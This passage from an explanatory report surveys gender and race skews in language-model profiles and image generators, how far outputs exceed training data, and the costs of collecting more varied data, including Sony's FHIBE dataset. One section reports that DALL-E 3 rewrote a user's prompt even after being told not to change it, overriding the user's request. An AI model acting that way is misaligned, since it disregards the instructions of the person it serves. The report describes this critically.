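Finally, in June 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. In the 34,560 résumés with these names, women were on average 1.6 years younger than men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés from 1 to 100, older applicants got higher scores. Each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, or only 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men.

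Guilbeault and colleagues describe ChatGPT's behaviour as amplification. In the résumés it writes, women are younger than men, an age gap that does not exist in the workforce. But the researchers did not measure ages in ChatGPT's training data, so it is unknown whether the gap is larger in the résumés than in that data. A model that copied text in which women are younger, without exaggerating the difference, would also make women younger in its résumés.

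### Language models that give a job one gender

When a model writes a résumé for a named applicant, the name usually determines the gender. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead left gender unspecified, asking four language models for a profile of someone in each of 41 US occupations. The researchers collected 10,000 profiles per job from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium, and 1,000 per job from DeepSeek V3.1.

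For a typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every person the same gender, while GPT-4 gave 99% of people the same gender and Gemini 89%. This is close to the rule of always picking the most likely answer, and it produces far less variety than the workforce has. But in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender was the opposite of the real one, and in 20 of those the model made most people women. All four models made most chefs women, although women are 23% of chefs. Gemini made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce.

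Exaggerating a male majority can't turn it into a female one, so unless the training text mentions mostly women in these jobs, something else must explain the reversals. van der Linden and colleagues suggest that developers adjusted the models to produce more diverse people and overshot. Their results conflict on whether the models produce too many women overall. The estimate for all four models together puts the share of women 6.1 percentage points too low for a typical job, but separate estimates for three of the four put it 7 to 11 points too high. The results show more clearly that the models lack variety within each job.

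The models distorted race as well. Averaged over jobs and models, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points below the official figures and the share of Black workers 9 points below, while the Hispanic share was 17 points above and the Asian share 12 points above. On a standard measure of variety, Gemini's mix of races within a job averaged 1.26, almost the same as the workforce's 1.32. But that average hides stereotyping in individual jobs such as housekeeping, where Gemini made 99.9% of workers Hispanic.

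A model can exaggerate the gender imbalance in an occupation while understating its gender pay gap. In the occupations with enough data, men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women in the same job. Three of the models usually gave men and women the same salary, and Gemini's median gap was $750.

### Image generators compared with the workforce

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial image generators in July and August 2025. Its 75 prompts described someone at work without implying a gender, and were split equally between jobs usually done by men, jobs usually done by women, and jobs with no strong association. Each model made one picture per prompt, apart from ten refusals. The table gives the percentage of men in the US workforce and in the pictures, with five of the models shown separately.

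| | Male-typed jobs | Neutral jobs | Female-typed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81.1 | 49.8 | 17.0 |
| All 13 models | 93.0 | 68.3 | 22.5 |
| Recraft V3 | 100 | 96 | 24 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96 | 88 | 16 |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96 | 44 | 16 |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96 | 40 | 4 |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64 | 44 | 37.5 |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify stereotypes relative to the workforce. The averages support this for male-typed jobs, where the models overrepresented men by 12 points. The models also overrepresented men in female-typed jobs, by 5.5 points, which made those pictures slightly less stereotyped than reality. (The paper's text instead reports a shortage of men of about the same size, which contradicts its averages.) The largest excess of men, 18.5 points, was in neutral jobs, where exaggerating stereotypes should change little. The models therefore seem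 to overrepresent men in general, as well as exaggerate stereotypes.

Each model made only about 25 pictures for each type of job, so a figure near 50% for a single model could be off by 20 points. The workforce shares are also less reliable than they appear, because Contreras asked four language models to find the labour statistics. Contreras works for Aymara, the company that makes the testing software. The software's judgement of gender agreed with a human's on 135 of 140 pictures.

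*Newer Is Not Fairer*, a larger audit, covers 8,000 pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion, with five prompt wordings for each of 20 occupations. The classifier DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people as men. Even in the ten jobs usually done by women, it labelled 57.6% as men, more than twice the share that Contreras found. Women make up 82% of social workers, but two of the versions showed only 22% women.

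Contreras tested commercial services, which may adjust prompts before making a picture, while *Newer Is Not Fairer* tested versions of Stable Diffusion run on the researchers' own computer. The choice of jobs explains little of the disagreement between the two audits. Men average about 19% of workers in the ten female-typed jobs in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, according to the official figures it gives, and 17% in Contreras's set.

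Some of the reference figures are doubtful, however. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (about 29% of janitors are women) or a housekeeper (about 89% are). The researchers used a combined figure of 46%, although they had classed the job as female-typed. "Scientist" covers both physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75% of whom are. These doubts affect the findings for individual jobs more than the overall result. Without the cleaners, the share of men in female-typed jobs would still be about 54%.

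The gender classifier is a more serious concern. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, one researcher checked DeepFace's answers on 50 random pictures and agreed with 48. But DeepFace labelled only 23.6% of all the people as women, which would be about 12 people in a sample of 50. If both mistakes were women labelled as men, it would have mislabelled 2 of about 14 women, or one in seven. In the web images described earlier, DeepFace also labelled a much higher share of people as men than another classifier did.

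Labelling gender by hand can give a very different count from a classifier's. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, generated 50 images per model for each of 30 prompts and judged gender themselves. They labelled every "nurse" from Stable Diffusion XL as a woman, whereas DeepFace had labelled 40% of that model's nurses as men. The two sets of images came from different prompts, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference, but the 57.6% figure needs to be checked by hand before anyone relies on it.

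The evidence is stronger for jobs usually done by men. Hammad and Sowah found that Stable Diffusion XL depicted only men as chief executives, and Contreras found that men made up at least 88% of the people in male-typed jobs for 11 of the 13 models.

Newer versions of Stable Diffusion were not reliably more balanced. DeepFace labelled 77.0% of the people in images from version 1.5 as men, 77.3% from 2.1, 81.0% from XL and 70.1% from 3 Medium. Version 3 Medium was more balanced for teachers and social workers, but it showed 98% of pilots as men, compared with between 80% and 88% in earlier versions. Its results also varied more with the wording of the prompt, so testing it with only one wording could be especially misleading.

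### Do the outputs exceed the training data?

Most of these audits compare a model with the workforce. That comparison can't separate amplification by the model from a skew that was already in its training pictures. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could make the other comparison because Stable Diffusion's training data is public. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions mention the job and made 500 new pictures with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured amplification, in percentage points, as

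|women's share of generated pictures − 50| − |women's share of training pictures − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones. The gap from an even split therefore grew from 25 points to 40, an amplification of 15 points. The average across all jobs and prompts was 12.57 points. This is puzzling, because training pushes a model to match its data, so the researchers looked more closely at the captions.

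More than half of the captions included the person's gender, and this was more common when that gender was unusual for the job. Captions included gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Suppose that 25 of 100 mechanics in the training pictures are women. About 8 of the women and 52 of the men would have captions without a gender, so women would make up only 13% of the pictures captioned simply "mechanic". A model that reproduces this proportion will show 13% women when a user types "mechanic", even though 25% of the mechanics in its training data are women.

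The real data followed this pattern. Among engineers whose captions did not mention gender, 10% were women, the same as in the generated pictures. *Newer Is Not Fairer* gives the official figure for the US workforce as 16%. The generated pictures are therefore 15 points more skewed than all the training pictures of engineers and 6 points more skewed than the workforce, but no more skewed than the training pictures whose captions most resemble the prompt.

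Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all the jobs, making the captions and prompts more alike each time.

| Training captions | Prompts | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All that mention the job | Short | 12.57 |
| Those that don't state a gender | Short | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompt | Short | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | Short | 4.35 |
| All that mention the job | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

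The last figure is low partly because many captions state a gender, and the model nearly always draws the gender stated. When the researchers used only captions that don't state a gender as prompts, amplification was 2.05 points. So the model exaggerated somewhat, but most of the apparent amplification came from comparing short prompts with fuller captions.

The amplification left after both restrictions varied with the prompt's wording, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of a …" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of a …". "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. The averages leave out jobs whose majority changed from one gender to the other, so they don't reflect reversals like those in the language models.

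If training captions mention gender only when it is unusual, the model associates the plain job title with a person of the usual gender. The cause makes no difference to someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten, but it matters to a developer, who could change the captions instead of the pictures. The researchers suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts that people type.

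Girrbach and colleagues tested the link between data and output for many more words. Their labels cover nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they computed the share of women in the pictures whose captions contain the word. They then made 100 pictures per word with each of two early versions of Stable Diffusion. A straight line based on the shares in the data predicted 64% of the variation between words in one version's output and 63% in the other's. For CLIP, a kind of model that scores how well a picture fits a text, the line predicted 57% to 71%, depending on which faces the researchers used.

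This is strong evidence that models take much of their skew from co-occurrence, meaning how often a word appears alongside pictures of women or men. But it doesn't show whether they amplify that skew, because a model that doubled every skew would fit a straight line as well as one that copied every skew exactly. The two Stable Diffusion versions also learned from a related collection, not from LAION-400M itself, and no one retrained them on altered data to test cause and effect. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the captions with these words came with pictures of non-white people.

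The collection contains harmful associations that a model could copy. Men were 57% more common in pictures whose captions contained crime-related words than in the labelled pictures overall. By the same comparison, people labelled as Black were 51% more common, and people labelled as Middle Eastern were about three times as common. The race labels are uncertain, as the human annotators' disagreements showed, but labelling errors could produce such large differences only if they varied with the subject of the caption.

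### Correcting the output

A company can change the mix of people in its pictures without retraining the model, most simply by rewriting the user's prompt before the model receives it. Hammad and Sowah saw this with OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which returns the revised prompt along with the picture. The prompt "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a white coat in a well-lit clinic. When they added an instruction not to change the prompt, the system rewrote it anyway, this time to describe a Middle Eastern man in his 40s.

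The rewriting probably explains why DALL-E 3's results skewed the opposite way from those of the other models. It drew more women than men for 28 of the 30 prompts. Women made up 82% of its surgeons, 78% of its chief executives and 73% of its pilots, though the researchers put their actual share of airline pilots at 5.8%. Hidden rewriting may also explain why an earlier comparison found a high share of women among DALL-E 3's senior physicians. The rewriting replaced one skew with another and overrode what the user asked for.

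A correction can also go wrong when the prompt has a right answer. In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of Black men as Nazi soldiers. After severe criticism, Google suspended its ability to make pictures of people, as Hammad and Sowah recount. Adding variety is reasonable for a prompt like "a doctor", since doctors can be of any race or gender, but a request for soldiers of a particular army in a particular decade limits who can accurately be shown. A system that adds variety needs to tell these requests apart, which it can't do if it applies the same rule to every prompt.

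Models differ widely, which is further evidence that developers' choices matter. In Contreras's test, the overall share of men was similar for Gen-4 (46.7%) and Nova Canvas (48.6%). But Gen-4 drew almost only men in male-typed jobs and almost only women in female-typed ones, while Nova Canvas was much more balanced in both. A company that checked only the overall share would rate the two models about equal.

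Contreras thinks Nova Canvas's balance most likely comes from rewriting prompts or filtering pictures, though Amazon's choice of training data could also explain it. Either way, a model can make good pictures without stereotyped output. Nova Canvas is also less accurate than several rivals when compared with the actual workforce. Men made up 37.5% of the people it drew in female-typed jobs, but only 17.0% of the people who hold those jobs. Its developers can't both balance the genders and match the workforce, for the reasons given in the discussion of image search.

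### When generated pictures become training data

People publish generated pictures on the web, where developers collect pictures to train new models. A skew in one model's output could therefore enter the training data of later models. None of these audits measured how many generated pictures of workers end up in training sets, so the size of the effect is unknown.

In the example of the job with 70% men, the skew can grow over repeated rounds of training if every new model squares and rescales the probabilities. If each new training set combines 80% pictures from the previous set with 20% generated pictures, the share of men in the data rises from 70% to 73% after one round and 84% after five. A model trained on that last set would generate 97% men. If new photographs with 70% men replace the pictures from the previous set each time, the share of men settles at about 74% in the data and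 89% in the output. If the models copied the proportions faithfully, the share would stay at 70% in both cases, apart from chance variation.

The loop can also reduce the skew, because pictures from a system like DALL-E 3 would add female surgeons and pilots to the web. But people publish only some of the pictures they generate. If they prefer pictures that show the usual gender for a job, as the participants in Kay's experiments did, the published pictures will be more skewed than the model's output.

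Captions could strengthen the effect. Someone who types "engineer" into an image generator and posts the result under that title adds another picture, probably of a man, to those whose captions don't state a gender. Those pictures seem to determine what the next user gets for the same word. Generated text can enter training data in a similar way. According to van der Linden and colleagues, designers and writers already use profiles written by language models, and for many jobs nearly all of those profiles describe people of one gender.

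## Looking for more varied data, and where the supply runs out

A developer who finds a shortage or skew in a training set usually looks for existing data before collecting anything new. The open web comes first because it is the largest and cheapest source. Developers then turn to archives and published works, institutional records, licensed collections, and data that communities gather about themselves. Each source has its own gaps, but nearly all of them include few people who are poor, live in the countryside or speak a language with few speakers.

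### Who is missing from each source

The open web contains little from people who don't use it. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026). For several groups, the table gives the share who are online and the representation ratio among internet users, with the world's population as the reference distribution.

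| Group | Online | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% | 1.22 |
| Low-income countries | 32% | 0.42 |
| Urban residents | 82% | 1.08 |
| Rural residents | 63% | 0.83 |
| Men | 79% | 1.04 |
| Women | 74% | 0.97 |
| Aged 15 to 24 | 86% | 1.13 |
| Everyone else | 74% | 0.97 |

Internet access explains only part of the shortage. The ratio for Arabic in Common Crawl's pages is about 0.13, far below the 0.42 for people in the poorest countries. People who are online add to the web's text in their own language only if they publish in it. ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) reports that most users have basic skills, but skills such as creating digital content are developing more slowly.

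English accounts for about half of all websites. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts Spanish second, at 6.0% in mid-August, and German third, at 5.9%. In Common Crawl's August 2026 collection, 122 languages each had less than 0.1% of the pages. The 1.7 billion figure in Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* is rough, because the accompanying table has speaker numbers for only seven of those languages.

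Archives and published works mostly contain the words of people whom editors or archivists chose to include. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews who writes the sources that developers commonly treat as good text. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but few of its editors are women or rural people. In 2018, racial minorities were 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff. Historical archives have tended to favour colonisers' accounts over those of the people they colonised.

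An institution's records cover the people who deal with it. Another ten years of photographs from one hospital would still leave out people who can't afford to see a doctor. Gururangan's team ran into this problem when they collected school newspapers from schools that used one company's website template. They note that the collection probably misses the poorest schools, which may have no website, and the richest, which may have built their own.

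With a licensed collection, someone else has already assembled the data and set the terms for using it. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, traced 3,916 public datasets to their origins. Organisations in North America and Europe made the datasets that hold 93% of the text, 61% of the speech hours and 60% of the video hours. Organisations in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of each. These figures show who decides what goes into the datasets, but they don't measure who appears in them, because a dataset's maker can include people from elsewhere.

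The data is also more restricted than its licences show. Only 21% of the text, by volume, carries a licence that rules out commercial use, but 99.8% has such a restriction on at least one of its sources. One common reason is that a company's language model wrote some of the text, and the company forbids using the model's output to build a competitor. YouTube supplies 71% of the video and 69% of the speech, and its terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site, even for videos whose makers have chosen a permissive licence. A developer who respects every restriction therefore has far less data to choose from than the catalogue lists.

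Partner communities can supply data that crawlers won't find. For example, volunteers record themselves reading sentences for Common Voice, and since December 2024 Common Crawl has invited speakers of languages other than English to contribute to its Web Languages Project. A few large efforts like these account for most of the growth in the number of languages that Longpre and colleagues counted. But they still depend on recruiting people who have an internet connection, some free time and a reason to take part.

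### What filters remove

Filtering before training removes some of the variety that a crawler collects. Developers filter raw web data because it is full of advertising, computer code, repeated legal notices and pornography, but many filters for image collections also discard every picture whose caption is not in English.

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting loss. They used SigLIP, a model that, like CLIP, scores how well a picture fits a text and can therefore classify a picture by choosing the best-fitting label. They trained some models only on pictures with English captions, some on pictures with captions in any language, and some on the same pictures as the second group but with every caption translated into English. Each model saw 10 billion examples, and the team trained three of each kind to measure chance variation. The table gives the average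 percentage of correct answers.

| Test | English captions only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household items from 63 countries | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Naming a photograph's country | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

An English-only model labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower. It correctly identified household items in 29.9% of pictures from the poorest homes and 62.4% of those from the richest, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. Training on the translated worldwide data reduced the gap to 27.4 points.

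Part of this improvement came from the translation. Without it, the worldwide data raised accuracy on household items by only 0.3 points, which could be chance. The country test is better evidence for the value of the pictures themselves, because it uses only the part of the model that processes images. With 25 examples from each country, both kinds of worldwide model beat the English-only one by more than 13 points.

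The English-only models did best on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries. A developer who chooses a filter by its ImageNet score will therefore pick the one that serves poorer homes worst. Pouget and colleagues partly solved this problem by training on the translated worldwide data and finishing with a shorter period on English captions. With five-sixths of the training on worldwide data, the model scored 70.3% on ImageNet, almost the same as the English-only models. It scored 45.9% on landmarks, keeping a little over a third of the gain there.

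A text filter can favour some writers even if it has no rule about language. OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with a classifier that estimated how closely each page resembled Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from the published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. The filter gave each article a score from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that the text was "high quality".

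Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. With other factors equal, a school in an entirely rural county scored 6.9 points out of 100 lower than one in an entirely urban county, and a doubling of local home values added one point. These effects are modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter made a much larger difference, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than those about food.

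The scores were mostly unrelated to other ideas of quality. News from unreliable outlets scored as high as news from reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning plays and poems scored below novels and non-fiction. The researchers did not train a language model on the filtered text, so they showed whose writing such a filter would tend to drop, but not how much worse a model would then work for those people.

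A later experiment did train models on filtered data, though with pictures. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested two filters, each used to select 5 billion pairs of pictures and captions, against an unfiltered English sample of the same size. The CLIP filter gave the best results on Western tests, but both filters did worse than no filter on tests of cultural diversity. Filtering for quality doesn't have to mean filtering for English, however. When Pouget's team removed the worst-matched 60% of their data, the worldwide models kept their advantage on the diverse tests.

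### Does a larger collection solve the problem?

A developer could find more data about a group that makes up a tiny share of the web by collecting more of the web. Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence for this approach. They assembled 100 billion pairs of pictures and captions, ten times as many as any earlier published collection, and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion from them. They trained every model for the same number of steps, so the models with smaller collections were trained on the same pairs repeatedly. The table gives the error rates of their largest model, in percent.

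| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Naming a photograph's country (Dollar Street) | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| Landmarks | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |

When the collection grew from 10 billion pairs to 100 billion, results on the usual Western tests hardly changed, but results on the culturally diverse tests improved significantly. Languages with little data also gained more than languages with a lot. Telugu, which has more than 80 million speakers, accounts for 0.036% of the pairs, or 3.6 million of the 10 billion and 36 million of the 100 billion. In the formula from Rolf and colleagues, part of a group's error depends on how many examples it has, not on its share of the data, so a larger collection can help a group even if the mix stays the same.

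A larger collection can't help with errors that come from the mix itself. When the models were shown a random picture from ImageNet and asked to choose between "male" and "female", they chose "male" about 85% of the time, whatever the size of the collection. They linked men with "manager" and women with "secretary" as strongly after 100 billion pairs as after 10 billion. Wang and colleagues report that the larger collection narrowed performance gaps between groups. The medium-sized model's gap between regions did fall, from 4.0 points to 2.8, but its gap between income groups rose from 29.8 to 30.4. Curves fitted to the household-items results suggest that an error of about 44% would remain after unlimited training on any of the three collections.

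Changing the mix helped where languages were scarce. Seven scarce languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Māori, together made up 0.8% of the data. When the researchers repeated examples in these languages until each made up 1%, results improved clearly in those seven and fell slightly in the others.

Wang's smaller collections were random samples of the largest, so they had the same mix by design. Real collections could become more varied as they grow, but there has been little progress since 2013. Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country contributes equally and approaches 1 when a single country contributes everything. By 2024 the datasets they studied came from 67 countries and covered 608 languages, far more than a decade earlier. Yet the coefficient for countries was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video, and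 none of these had changed significantly. As new countries and languages were added, the largest contributors also supplied more data.

One reason is that many collections draw on the same pages. C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three widely used sets of training text, are all filtered versions of Common Crawl. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) reports that C4 draws on 15.9 million websites, of which 10.1 million are also in both RefinedWeb and Dolma. A developer who combined all three would get many pages two or three times and little text from new writers.

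The mix of languages on the web is shifting slowly, if at all. In W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), English falls from 55.6% of websites in 2015 to 49.6% in February 2026, but in between it rises to 63.6% in 2022, while German drops from 6.0% to 2.0% and then recovers. Websites don't change language that quickly, so at least some of this movement probably comes from how W3Techs samples websites.

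### The arithmetic of combined groups

People missing from a dataset are much harder to find when they are defined by several traits at once. Two sexes, six skin types, five age bands and twenty regions make 2 × 6 × 5 × 20 = 1,200 combinations. Including 100 people from each would take at least 120,000 people, and more if recruitment overfilled some combinations. Even then, if a model is wrong about 20% of the 100 people in a combination, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so a test could miss a fairly large error gap between two combinations.

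Without targeting, the numbers grow quickly. Suppose a combination consists of one sex (half the population), a skin type that one person in ten has, an age band with another tenth, and a region with a fiftieth. If the traits are unrelated, the combination occurs in

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0001

of the population, or one person in 10,000. A random sample would need a million people to include a hundred of them on average, and it would fall short of a hundred nearly half the time. To be 95% sure of reaching a hundred, it would need about 1.17 million.

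Knowing where to look saves most of this effort. In the right region, one person in 200 has the combination, so a sample of 20,000 would include a hundred such people on average. With a list that also gave people's ages, a sample of 2,000 would be enough.

A developer could instead search a large collection with a classifier. Suppose it recognises 90% of the people in the rare combination and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million photographs, it would find 90 of the 100 people along with about 10,000 others. Checking these roughly 10,100 pictures by hand is practical, but the ten people the classifier missed might be the least typical of the group and so the most useful for variety.

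A team can also settle for less than full coverage. If it recruits 100 people for each pairing of region and skin type, spread evenly over ages and sexes, it needs 12,000 people instead of 120,000. Every pair of traits, such as old age and a given region, then has at least 100 people. But each combination of all four traits has only ten, so the team could detect a problem with dark skin or with old age but not one that affects only older women with dark skin in a single region.

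### Websites that restrict collection

The web is also becoming less available to developers. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should not visit. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 55.6% of the million most visited sites have one. Crawlers can ignore the file, but *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research finding that the major AI crawlers whose owners promise to respect it generally do.

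*Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre and colleagues, tracked these requests from 2016 to April 2024 using archived copies of about 14,000 sites. It measured how much of the text in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma came from sites that fully blocked at least one of the main organisations whose crawls are used for AI training. Across the whole collections, the share rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The increase was greatest for news sites, from 3% to nearly 45% of their text.

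No single developer lost that much, because a site counted as restricted even if it blocked only one company. Among C4's largest sites, those that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text, those that blocked Common Crawl 13.3%, and those that blocked Meta 4.1%. Terms of service were stricter than robots.txt, and 45% of C4's text came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or use in AI. Most crawlers don't read these terms, but a site's owner might be able to enforce them in court.

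The team forecast that the share of text from blocked sites would rise by another two to four percentage points by April 2025, to between 7% and 11%. Swiss developers have since measured the loss directly. For *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, they removed every site that blocked popular AI crawlers, including pages collected before the block. This cut their English text by about 8%, from 4.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 4.5 trillion, and their text in other languages by about 4%, from 47 trillion to 45 trillion.

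These restrictions therefore affect English more than other languages. Among the others, *Apertus* reports that the losses were mainly in European languages with plenty of text. Respecting the blocks makes the language mix slightly more even by removing text from the languages that have the most, but it doesn't add any text in languages that have little.

The loss of pictures is harder to measure because it depends on how a developer treats sites whose preferences are unknown. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which extends the model to images, reports that removing only the sites known to have opted out would cut about 2% of MINT-1T, a large image-text collection, while keeping only sites listed in the project's robots.txt database would cut about 96%. Some image collections record only the service that stores a picture, not the site that published it, so a developer can't check the publisher's wishes.

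It is still unclear whether some regions lose more than others, because Longpre and colleagues recorded each site's purpose but not its country. Totals by language can also hide a serious loss. News makes up a disproportionate share of the blocked text, and a small language may have only two or three professional news sites. If one of them blocks crawlers, the language could keep 99% of its pages but lose much of its carefully edited writing about current events.

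## Collecting new data from people: cost, consent and law

When no web crawl, archive or licensed collection covers a group well, a developer can recruit its members and collect new data from them. The best-documented recent example is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI published in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and territories. The main accounts of how Sony AI made it are *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, by Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), and the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, by Hutiri and Hoag (2025).

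### Setting targets and recruiting people

Sony first aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups, defined by combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry. It then considered ten data vendors, companies that pay people to supply photographs or labels. It ran a small trial with six and hired four, three of which supplied the photographs.

The collected photographs missed the target, with about 45% coming from Africa, 41% from Asia and Oceania, and only 4.4% from Europe. Older people and people with lighter skin were underrepresented. This is nearly the reverse of the usual skew in web images, but low-income countries still supplied only 0.3% of the photographs, although roughly 8% of the world's people live there.

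Some of the recruitment rules made such gaps more likely. Participants needed photographs from a digital camera or phone released in 2011 or later, with at least eight megapixels. They also had to answer two of three multiple-choice English questions correctly, because all the project's documents were in English. This test kept people from signing a form they couldn't read, but it ruled out most of the world's population. Translating the forms would have given the same protection without excluding these people, but it would have cost more.

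Sony also excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and the US states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. It probably excluded the four states because they have strict laws on biometric or other personal data. More than a quarter of Americans live in them.

### Consent, and the right to take it back

Before people joined, the vendors had to tell them what the project was for, how much it paid, and that their photographs and personal details would be public. They also had to warn people that strangers might misuse the pictures, for example to make deepfakes. Everyone who agreed to appear in a photograph signed a consent form, including friends who posed alongside the main participant. Vendors could not pay participants to recruit others or help them through the sign-up, because this might make people feel pressured or rushed. Sony used an image generator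 to paint over bystanders, licence plates and other private details, and staff then checked every picture by hand.

Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony promises to handle each withdrawal request within 30 days. It checks the person's identity, publishes a new version without their pictures and tells everyone who downloaded the dataset to delete the old version. It also tries to replace the missing pictures with similar ones. No one's data can stay in the collection for more than 20 years. Sony therefore has to keep a list of users, answer requests and recruit replacements for as long as the dataset exists.

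The consent form explains that withdrawal has limits. Withdrawing can't undo research or software that other people have already produced with the pictures, and it works only if users delete their old copies.

### Self-description, payment and fraud

Participants described their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. They could choose several answers or write their own, and for some questions they could decline to answer. This avoids relying on strangers' guesses, which often conflicted for the web images described earlier. Sony asked for pronouns instead of gender identity because people usually share their pronouns more openly. It asked for ancestry instead of race because racial categories differ from country to country.

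Sony also asked participants about disability and pregnancy, but to protect their privacy it publishes only the totals. Outside researchers therefore can't use this data to check whether a model works worse for disabled people.

Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time a task took. The median payment to people in the photographs was 12 times that minimum. Vendors offered more to groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, but higher pay also gave people a reason to pose as members of those groups. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 photographs because the sender might not have been the person shown. They then searched the web for pictures of 400 people chosen at random from the 2,017 who remained, and found pictures of 14 (3.5%).

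Sony removed those 14 people too. If the same rate held among the 1,617 people it did not search for, about 57 of them would also have had pictures online. Having a picture online doesn't prove fraud, since people can submit photographs of themselves that they have already posted. The checks also disproportionately removed pictures of older people and people with lighter skin, which worsened two of the shortages in the dataset.

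### What the collection cost, and what it can be used for

Sony published only 36% of the photographs it collected.

| | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Collected | 28,703 |
| Removed for poor quality or not following instructions | 6,868 |
| Removed for problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
| Removed because the sender might not be the person shown | 3,848 |
| Removed for other reasons, including thinning out overrepresented groups | 1,814 |
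| Published | 10,318 |

The photographs cost nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal services and the online platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was about $74 per published photograph, excluding the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who contributed at least part-time over two to three years. By comparison, Xiang and colleagues put the cost of GeoDE, a collection of 61,940 pictures without people in them, at $1.08 per image, also excluding researchers' time.

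At Sony's price and rejection rate, a million usable photographs would cost about $30 million before any fixed costs. A large AI company could afford that, but most university laboratories could not. Filling a particular gap costs less. The clinic in the earlier example needed about 5,830 more photographs of darker-skinned patients, which would cost about $174,000 at the same rates. The actual cost would probably be higher, because each photograph would also need a reliable diagnosis.

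Sony's terms allow developers to use FHIBE to test models but not to train them, except to train tools that detect or reduce bias. A developer can therefore use it to find a gap in a model's error rates between groups, but can't add its photographs to the model's training set to close that gap.

FHIBE's photographs are also less varied than those on the web. Xiang and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which rises as the images in a collection differ more. FHIBE scored 70, while three collections of web images scored 86, 94 and 151. Two earlier collections made with consent scored 29 and 42. People in FHIBE tend to stand near the camera and in the middle of the frame, which probably helps explain why models did better on it than on web images in many tasks. Models may therefore make more errors on ordinary photographs than their results on FHIBE suggest.

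### What it found in existing models

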